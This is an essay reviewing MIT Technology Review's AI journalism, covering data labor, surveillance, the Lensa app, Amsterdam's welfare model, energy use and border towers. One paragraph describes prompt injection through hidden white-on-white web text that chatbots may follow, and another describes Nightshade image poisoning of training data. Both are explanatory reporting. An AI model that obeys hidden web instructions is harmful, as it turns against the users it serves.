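Hao's last large project for the magazine was a four-part series in April 2022. The Pulitzer Center and a science journalism fellowship at MIT paid for part of it, and according to the Pulitzer Center (2022), she worked with the reporters Heidi Swart, Nadine Freischlad and Andrea Paola Hernández. Her introduction, MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), took up an argument that scholars had been making for several years, that AI companies resemble the colonial powers that seized land and forced people to work. In this argument, the companies collect data from people with little say in the matter and hire cheap labor in poor countries, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. Hao compared who gains and who loses, but wrote that calling this a repetition of colonial violence would diminish what colonized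 people had suffered.

The article on Venezuela made the best case for the comparison. Deep learning systems need people to label their examples, for instance by marking every pedestrian in hours of video from a car. When Venezuela's economy collapsed, many educated people with internet connections had no other work. By mid-2018, about 200,000 Venezuelans had registered with two labeling companies, Hive Micro and Spare5, making up three-quarters of their workers. MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022) centered on Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, who labeled data for Appen and gave her name despite the company's threats to retaliate. She had once averaged $70 a week. By 2022, she made only $6 to $8 in some weeks, less than the $10 minimum for withdrawing money, and at other times made $300 in a few hours. She had to stay near her computer because a good task could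 disappear within seconds.

The reporters also read training materials from Scale AI, a competitor, and gained access to a chat server for its Venezuelan workers. Workers there complained that payments were weeks or months late. One woman had screenshots of an eight-month dispute that customer service marked as resolved without paying her. A Scale executive replied that company records showed no outstanding payments. Appen's technology chief said the company adjusted its rates to the local minimum wage.

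Nobody forced Venezuelans to do this work, and for some it was a lifeline, as MIT Technology Review acknowledged. It quoted an investor in Scale who thought labeling data in an air-conditioned café was better than pulling a rickshaw, and he was probably right about that choice. But a job can be better than the alternatives and still be run unfairly. The reporters had good evidence that platforms changed pay and rules without giving workers any say, which is a fair complaint whether or not "colonial" is the right word for it.

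The comparison was harder to defend in South Africa. Pulitzer Center's *South Africa's Private Surveillance Machine Is Fueling a Digital Apartheid* (2022) described Vumacam, a company with more than 6,600 cameras, most of them in Johannesburg. Security firms rent the video, and software alerts their staff to wanted cars or "unusual" behavior. In one control room, the reporters saw alerts for a man running and a woman texting in a hallway. A researcher compared the system to the passbooks that the apartheid government used to restrict the movement of Black people. Vumacam's spokesperson called the activists' concerns malicious propaganda and said the system existed to prevent crime. Unlike the passbook laws, the cameras cover everyone who passes, so the comparison depends on whom guards stop. The reporters gave reasons to expect unequal treatment but no figures for it. They had better evidence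 on accountability, because users could add a license plate to a private watch list without anyone checking why.

The other two parts were more hopeful. Ride-hailing drivers in Indonesia organized to resist the algorithms that managed them, and a Māori couple in New Zealand kept control of recordings they were using to revive their language. In *Why AI must be decolonized to fulfill its true potential* (2023), the British policy institute Chatham House used the series as evidence when arguing for reporting rules for the digital economy.

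After Hao left for The Wall Street Journal, she combined her work on OpenAI and on colonialism in a book, *Empire of AI* (2025). She wrote that a data center Google had proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley (2025) pointed out that this implied each resident used about a fifth of a liter a day. Hao (2025) traced the error to a government document that labeled cubic meters as liters, and corrected the ratio to about 1.05, assuming the center drew as much water as it could.

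Masley praised the correction but still disagreed with parts of her presentation. He had also argued that a country accepting a data center may simply be trading some water for taxable industry. That is a fair description if the people who lose the water have a say in the trade, which residents of Cerrillos were demanding.

### Melissa Heikkilä and the people in the data

Heikkilä arrived in May 2022. Besides Politico, she had worked at The Economist and the Finnish newspaper Helsingin Sanomat, according to Talking Biz News. One of her first pieces was a guide to the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, then a draft that few Americans had heard of. The law bans a few uses of AI and puts strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. When negotiators agreed on the text in December 2023, she explained that it would set binding rules, leave companies room to decide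 how some applied to them, and exempt military uses. In a third guide, in March 2024, she told readers what would change for them, including a right to complain about AI systems.

Heikkilä's reporting on artists began with Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes. In September 2022 she reported that users of Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, had put his name in about 93,000 prompts to ask for his style, according to a site that collected them. Picasso's name appeared in about 2,000. These counts don't measure how much work Rutkowski lost. He had not agreed to this use of his name, and he worried that imitations would bury his own work in search results. A year later she wrote about Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago that lets artists make invisible changes to their images that corrupt any model trained on them. In the researchers' tests, 300 altered pictures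 were enough to make Stable Diffusion draw cats when someone asked for dogs.

She reported on personal data by trying the systems herself. In August 2022 she asked GPT-3 about her editor in chief, Honan. It correctly placed him in San Francisco but gave the wrong phone number and credit card number. The example showed that a model can repeat true details that someone never expected to see collected in one place, and can also generate false ones. European law gives people a right to have false data about them corrected, but a company can't easily find and change one fact among a model's billions of connections.

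In her best-known test, that December, Heikkilä tried Lensa, a Prisma Labs app that turned selfies into fanciful portraits. Business Insider reported nearly 6 million downloads that month. Of the 100 portraits the app made of Heikkilä, who has Asian heritage, 16 showed her topless and another 14 put her in very skimpy clothes and sexualized poses. In MIT Technology Review's *The Viral AI avatar App Lensa Undressed Me* (2022), she wrote that the app had portrayed her male colleagues as astronauts, explorers and inventors. A colleague with Chinese heritage got results much like hers, while a white female colleague got far fewer sexualized images.

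Heikkilä began her explanation with the training data. As IAPP's *Popular AI avatar creator can produce nonconsensual explicit images of users* (2022) summarized it, Lensa used Stable Diffusion, a model trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of internet images. Aylin Caliskan, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Heikkilä that the number of sexualized images of women online could skew such a model.

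Heikkilä's test proves that the app could produce nude pictures of a user who had not asked for them, but it can't establish how often this happened to other people. Even for her own selfies, 30 sexualized images out of 100 could, by chance, come from an underlying rate anywhere from about 20% to 40%. Her comparison with colleagues involved only a few people, whose photographs differed in many ways besides ethnicity. Her most informative check was to run the app again with its male setting. The new portraits showed her fully clothed, sometimes in a white coat like a doctor's or a chef's. Because the face was the same, the setting is the most likely cause of the difference. To measure the effect of race, someone would have to repeat the test with many volunteers and similar photographs.

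Artists had their own complaint, that Lensa sold cheap portraits based on what a model had learned from their work. Smithsonian Magazine's *Is Popular A.I. Photo App Lensa Stealing From Artists?* reported Prisma's reply that the portraits were not exact copies of any particular artwork. That reply addressed copying, but not the charge that the company had used the work without permission or payment.

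In December 2024, shortly before she left, Heikkilä reported on a study of where this data comes from. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of more than 50 researchers, had traced the origins of nearly 4,000 public datasets. Until the late 2010s, developers used varied sources, including encyclopedias, parliamentary transcripts and weather reports. Then they turned to whatever they could collect in bulk from the web, and YouTube became the main source of video. More than 90% of the datasets came from Europe and North America, and fewer than 4% from Africa. The audit covered only public datasets, and the largest companies keep theirs secret. Still, it provided figures on a subject Heikkilä had mostly covered through individual cases. At the Financial Times she continued to write about privacy, including in her exchange with Guo.

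### The Algorithm

Hao wrote the magazine's weekly AI newsletter, The Algorithm, followed by Heikkilä and then James O'Donnell. The Webby Awards named it one of the best newsletters on the internet in 2019, when Hao was writing it (Roush, 2022, *MIT Tech Review's Hao is leaving*). Each writer used it to explore ideas about the subjects of their longer work.

Hao often used the newsletter to teach. In an issue from February 2019, she explained how bias gets into an AI system, starting before anyone collects data, when a company decides what to predict. Her main example was a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned from past decisions to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Engineers made it ignore such words, but it still favored words that men used more often, such as "executed". The issue contained little news but is still a good introduction to the problem.

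Heikkilä's issues followed the week's news more closely and were more openly opinionated. In April 2023, during the debate over an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, she wrote about a security flaw in AI products already on sale. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page as white text on a white background, and a chatbot that reads the page may follow them. She predicted a "glitchy, spammy, scammy" internet and said nobody knew how to fix the flaw. More than two years later, OpenAI conceded that the problem would probably never be fully solved.

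O'Donnell, who otherwise reports mainly on how police forces, armies and companies use AI, has tended to begin with an argument about policy. In April 2025 he discussed an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, who proposed treating AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, whose effects would take decades to spread. He focused on what governments would do differently if they believed this, such as strengthening institutions instead of racing China. He ran no tests of his own, which Heikkilä might have done, and explained less of the technology than Hao did, but he made clear why an academic dispute might matter in Washington.

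The magazine also runs The Algorithm as a print column, where a piece has to stay interesting for two months. In 2026 it added a second AI newsletter, Making AI Work, a short email course on how people use AI in fields such as health care, education and finance. The course is meant for readers who must decide whether to use AI tools at work, and it includes practical advice, which The Algorithm seldom gave. The first lesson was about doctors at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who use Microsoft software to write up their conversations with patients.

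## Investigating AI in surveillance, welfare, war and energy

Newsletters and product stories mostly depend on what other people have published or are willing to say that week, while an investigation usually begins with something nobody has published, such as how a city's software scores welfare applicants. Getting that information may take months. Records requests, leaked files and data analysis also require skills that few reporters have, so a small magazine often shares the work with other newsrooms. In return, it gets evidence that outsiders can check and relies less on anonymous witnesses for its conclusions.

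Since Hao left in 2022, most of MIT Technology Review's large AI investigations have come from Eileen Guo and James O'Donnell.

### Eileen Guo on people whose data trained AI

In April 2022 Guo and Adi Renaldi, a freelance journalist in Indonesia, published an investigation of Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency company that Sam Altman had co-founded. Its representatives scanned people's irises with a metal ball called the Orb so that nobody could claim its free currency twice. By March 2022 Worldcoin had scanned 450,000 people in 24 countries, 14 of them developing nations, and it wanted a billion sign-ups by 2023, according to figures from the investigation quoted in *Worldcoin's First Half-Million Test Users Are Treated More Like Unconsenting Subjects*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy.

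Guo and Renaldi interviewed more than 35 people in six countries. In Indonesian villages, Worldcoin's representatives had offered cash or AirPods for a scan, sometimes paid local officials, and explained little about what the company wanted. A 2023 article in MIT Technology Review repeated the main findings that the representatives used deceptive marketing, took more personal data than the company acknowledged, and failed to get meaningful informed consent. The company also used the data to train AI models. The interviews are too few to establish how often any of this happened, but people in countries far apart told similar stories, so a single bad contractor is unlikely to explain them.

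Alex Blania, Worldcoin's chief executive, replied that the reporters had looked at a test conducted by a few people at a young company. Pixel Envy objected that a company planning to grow to a billion users within a year can't use that excuse, and that even a tiny company can tell people what it will do with scans of their eyes. In 2023 Guo was still pointing out that Worldcoin had not said whether it had deleted the data from its test phase, as The Conversation noted in *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system*. In 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered Worldcoin to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya, partly because it had offered people cryptocurrency in exchange for their consent.

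Guo's December 2022 investigation of robot vacuums began with 15 leaked images that the magazine had obtained. Contract workers in Venezuela had posted them in online groups, and one, from 2020, showed a woman on a toilet. In Marketplace's radio interview *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online*, Guo explained that iRobot, which makes the Roomba, had recorded the images in the homes of people testing its vacuums, not in customers' homes. iRobot then shared them with companies such as Scale AI, whose workers label obstacles in pictures so that the vacuums can learn to avoid them. Scale alone received more than two million images from iRobot, according to the technology site HotHardware. Eight months earlier, Hao's series on AI and colonialism had described the same kind of workers, mainly as people whom the platforms treated unfairly, whereas Guo's story was about the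 people in the pictures those workers had to look at.

iRobot confirmed that the images were real and said the testers had agreed to share their data. Several testers later told Guo they had not understood that people outside the company would see the pictures. That same year Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, had hired a security firm to examine a Roomba, and the firm found no problems, as Mozilla's *iRobot Roombas* recounts. Such an examination covers the device, whereas these pictures leaked long after they had left it.

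### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

Dutch governments have a bad record with algorithms that look for fraud. In one national scandal over child care benefits, officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the cabinet resigned in 2021. Journalists had usually studied systems like that one, which were poorly designed from the start. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) explained that such cases can't show whether a carefully designed system would be fair. Amsterdam had tried to build one, called Smart Check. Guo investigated it with Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun of Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, and with the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Heikkilä contributed reporting.

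Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get similar records elsewhere, but Amsterdam handed over its code and documents at once. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The process took eight months and required some trust. The city could not exactly reproduce a few of its own earlier results, but the totals largely agreed with its internal reports.

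The model was meant to replace the caseworker who decides which applications to investigate. City staff trained it on 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. Anyone who scored above 0.56 was sent to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the person's home. The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a score. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it did investigate, and save €2.4 million a year.

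To test for bias, the city had to decide what to count. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compared Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version of the model in four ways:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Everyone flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
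| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but it had a higher false discovery rate for Dutch applicants, meaning that a larger share of those it flagged were flagged wrongly. The figures imply that reviewers judged that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data needed an investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch. Some of that difference may come from the reviewers' prejudices. But as long as the difference exists, no model that wrongly flags anyone can treat the two groups equally on all four measures.

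Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The city would have called the model fair if it wrongly flagged 15% of each group, even though, in this data, applicants who had done nothing wrong would then have had a 37% chance of being investigated if they were non-Dutch and a 28% chance if they were Dutch.

In the first tests, in 2022, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then checked its caseworkers in the same way, which governments rarely do, and found that they made more mistakes about women and Dutch citizens.

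To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to cases of non-Western applicants who had needed an investigation, and more weight to cases of those who hadn't needed one. They did the opposite for Western applicants. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Other gaps grew, including the one between parents and other applicants.

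From June to August 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had but was hardly better at finding applications with errors. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch citizens than foreigners, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Lighthouse had a convincing explanation for the extra investigations. Over half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the 0.56 cutoff was too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If the model wrongly flagged, say, about 10% of the men, a gap of 22% would not be very surprising in a sample of this size. According to Lighthouse, the model had replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so the city could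 only compare the model's results with earlier ones. But the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the magazine's article, says a person also reviewed each application.

The city had promised in the Dutch Algorithm Register to decide after the pilot whether the method was better for residents. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with so much bias. Paul de Koning, who managed the project, admitted the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate, but he wanted another 12 months to improve it. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

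Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it was also a choice, because the city went back to caseworkers its own analysis had found biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold machines to a higher standard than officials. The best evidence for Berkers's complaint is that Amsterdam had several times postponed a promised report on its caseworkers' biases.

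Critics had objected before the city had any results. In March 2022 a council of benefit recipients and their advocates told the city to stop, arguing that it was disproportionate to score everyone when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, warned that a model made fair to migrants in general could still be unfair to migrant women, and that such biases would be hard to find. Better engineering might have helped with de Zwart's concern, but not with the council's objection to scoring everyone. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that in a later study of benefit recipients, even a right to appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI decisions.

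De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. It would use much of the same data, and someone flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter instead of being investigated.

### James O'Donnell on prisons and the Pentagon

Prisoners have even less chance than welfare applicants to object to how others use their data. In December 2025 O'Donnell reported that Securus Technologies, which runs phone and video calls for American prisons and jails, had trained AI models on years of prisoners' conversations, including one model trained on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. Securus was testing its models on calls, texts and emails to look for signs that someone was planning a crime. The system flags a passage, a person reviews it, and investigators at the prison follow up.

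Kevin Elder, the company's president, said its monitoring had helped disrupt human trafficking and gang activity, but the company did not give O'Donnell any case that the new models had uncovered. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prison rights group Worth Rises, said prisoners know the company records their calls but not that it trains AI on them, and that they can't freely consent when they have no other way to talk to their families. A spokesperson replied that the training was meant to find broad patterns, not to target individuals, and did not directly say whether prisoners could opt out. Yet Elder had said investigators could use the tool on particular people they suspected. O'Donnell had no error rates to report. Few calls involve planning a crime, so a model that wrongly flags even one innocent call in a hundred could produce mostly false alarms.

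In March 2026 O'Donnell reported that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train models on classified data. The military already used models such as Anthropic's Claude to answer questions about classified material. Training, unlike answering questions, changes the model itself, so secrets could later appear in its answers. A defense official told O'Donnell that the training would happen in secure data centers, that the military would still own the data, and that company employees with security clearances might see it in rare cases. The Pentagon would first test models trained on unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

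Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought officials could keep the secrets from the companies and the public. He worried more about leaks within the military, such as a model giving an agent's name to someone not allowed to know it. The Pentagon did not comment before publication. O'Donnell's main source was anonymous, and officials sometimes describe plans to reporters to see how people react, so the article is good evidence of an intention but not of a decision.

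Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon had cleared eight companies' AI systems that May for use on networks that handle secret data, though some of the contracts were still unfinished. The clearance brought the companies closer to classified work, but did not by itself allow them to train their models on the data on those networks.

### How much energy a request uses

In May 2025, after six months' work, O'Donnell and Casey Crownhart, who covers climate and energy, published "We did the math on AI's energy footprint". OpenAI, Google and most of their competitors did not say how much electricity a single request used, so O'Donnell and Crownhart turned to open models, which anyone can download. Researchers can run these models on their own computers and measure the power they use. Scientists at the University of Michigan and the AI company Hugging Face helped them.

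The scientists measured the electricity the AI chips used. For text and images, O'Donnell and Crownhart then doubled the result to account for cooling, other processors and the rest of the data center. Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B used 57 joules for a typical answer, or 114 after doubling, Futurism reported. The programmer Simon Willison listed the other text and image results on his blog, and Energy Central, a site for the power industry, reported the video result. The table lists these results beside figures two companies published later.

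| Request | Joules | Watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Text, small model (Llama 3.1 8B) | 114 | 0.03 |
| Text, large model (Llama 3.1 405B) | 6,706 | 1.9 |
| Image (Stable Diffusion 3 Medium) | 2,282 | 0.6 |
| Five-second video (CogVideoX) | 3.4 million | 940 |
| Average ChatGPT query, according to OpenAI | about 1,200 | 0.34 |
| Median Gemini text prompt, according to Google | about 860 | 0.24 |

An image took less energy than an answer from the large text model because the image model is much smaller. A video took about 500 times as much as the most energy-intensive text answer. In one of the article's examples, a person asks 15 questions, makes ten images and generates three short videos, using 2.9 kilowatt-hours in all. Almost all of that comes from the videos, so the total could easily mislead a reader who only asks questions.

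The figures cover only the use of a finished model, and exclude the energy used to train it and to run the user's device. The text tests also left out models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which can use far more energy. The most popular chatbots are closed models, so their makers might run them more or less efficiently than the researchers ran the open ones.

Altman gave the ChatGPT figure in a blog post in June 2025, and Google published its own in August. In *Power Hungry*, its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, the magazine said these figures had validated its estimates. Both fall between its two results for text, but the higher result is nearly 60 times the lower, so almost any plausible number would have fallen between them. Google's breakdown supports the estimates better, because its AI chips used 58% of the energy for a prompt, fairly close to the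 half that O'Donnell and Crownhart had assumed.

Altman did not explain what an "average" query was or how OpenAI had measured it. In *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, Joshi argued that companies had learned to release a few convenient numbers before their critics could supply the missing information. The French company Mistral published more information, which outside reviewers checked. Willison quoted its estimate that a 400-token answer (roughly a page of text) caused 1.14 grams of carbon emissions and used 45 milliliters of water. These figures can't be compared directly with the magazine's, which are for electricity.

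The article also reported that American data centers used about 200 terawatt-hours in 2024, and that researchers projected AI alone could use up to 326 by 2028, the amount used by 22% of American households. Willison complained that writers on this subject, including O'Donnell and Crownhart, tend to treat very different technologies as one thing called "AI". In *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, Masley welcomed the new estimates for single prompts but found some of the framing very misleading. Both complaints are mostly about presentation, and the measurements are still useful.

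In March 2026 MIT Technology Review announced that the article was a finalist for a National Magazine Award in reporting. The Atavist Magazine won the prize for Drew Philp's story about hospital workers during the war in Tigray, Ethiopia, as Nieman Storyboard's *Scenes from National Magazine Award winners* (2026) reported.

### Deaths near border surveillance towers

Guo and O'Donnell worked with Times of San Diego, a local news site, on a 15-month investigation published in September 2026. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) opens with José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico on 8 April 2024 within range of three new towers. The defense company Anduril had built them to spot people automatically. He was later found dead of exposure, 360 feet from the nearest tower.

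No agency had a full record of such deaths. The reporters combined lists from humanitarian groups with more than 4,000 pages of records from 14 Texas counties, some of which charged as much as $1,300. They compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found remains with the positions of about 600 towers, and used satellite images to check that each tower was already standing. The investigation found over 1,050 deaths, according to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026). The deaths occurred between 2015 and early 2026, more than 110 of them within range of Anduril's towers. The true number is probably higher, because the reporters could not locate about 200 of the government's towers.

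Anduril replied that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operates the towers, and that a death nearby doesn't mean a tower missed someone. The second point is correct, because a tower may have sent an alert that no agent answered. The reporters couldn't check whether this had happened, since the Border Patrol doesn't disclose its alerts and usually doesn't keep the footage, according to *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026). The best evidence against the software came from agents, who said it had mistaken groups of people for cattle. The count also can't show whether towers save lives overall, because that depends on how many people agents rescued after an alert.

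CBP could answer much of this by comparing its own alerts with the deaths. O'Donnell and Guo's sources said it had never done so, although it has been able to since at least 2015. CBP plans to spend $1 billion on nearly 1,500 more towers by 2034, and the law now requires all of them to have AI.
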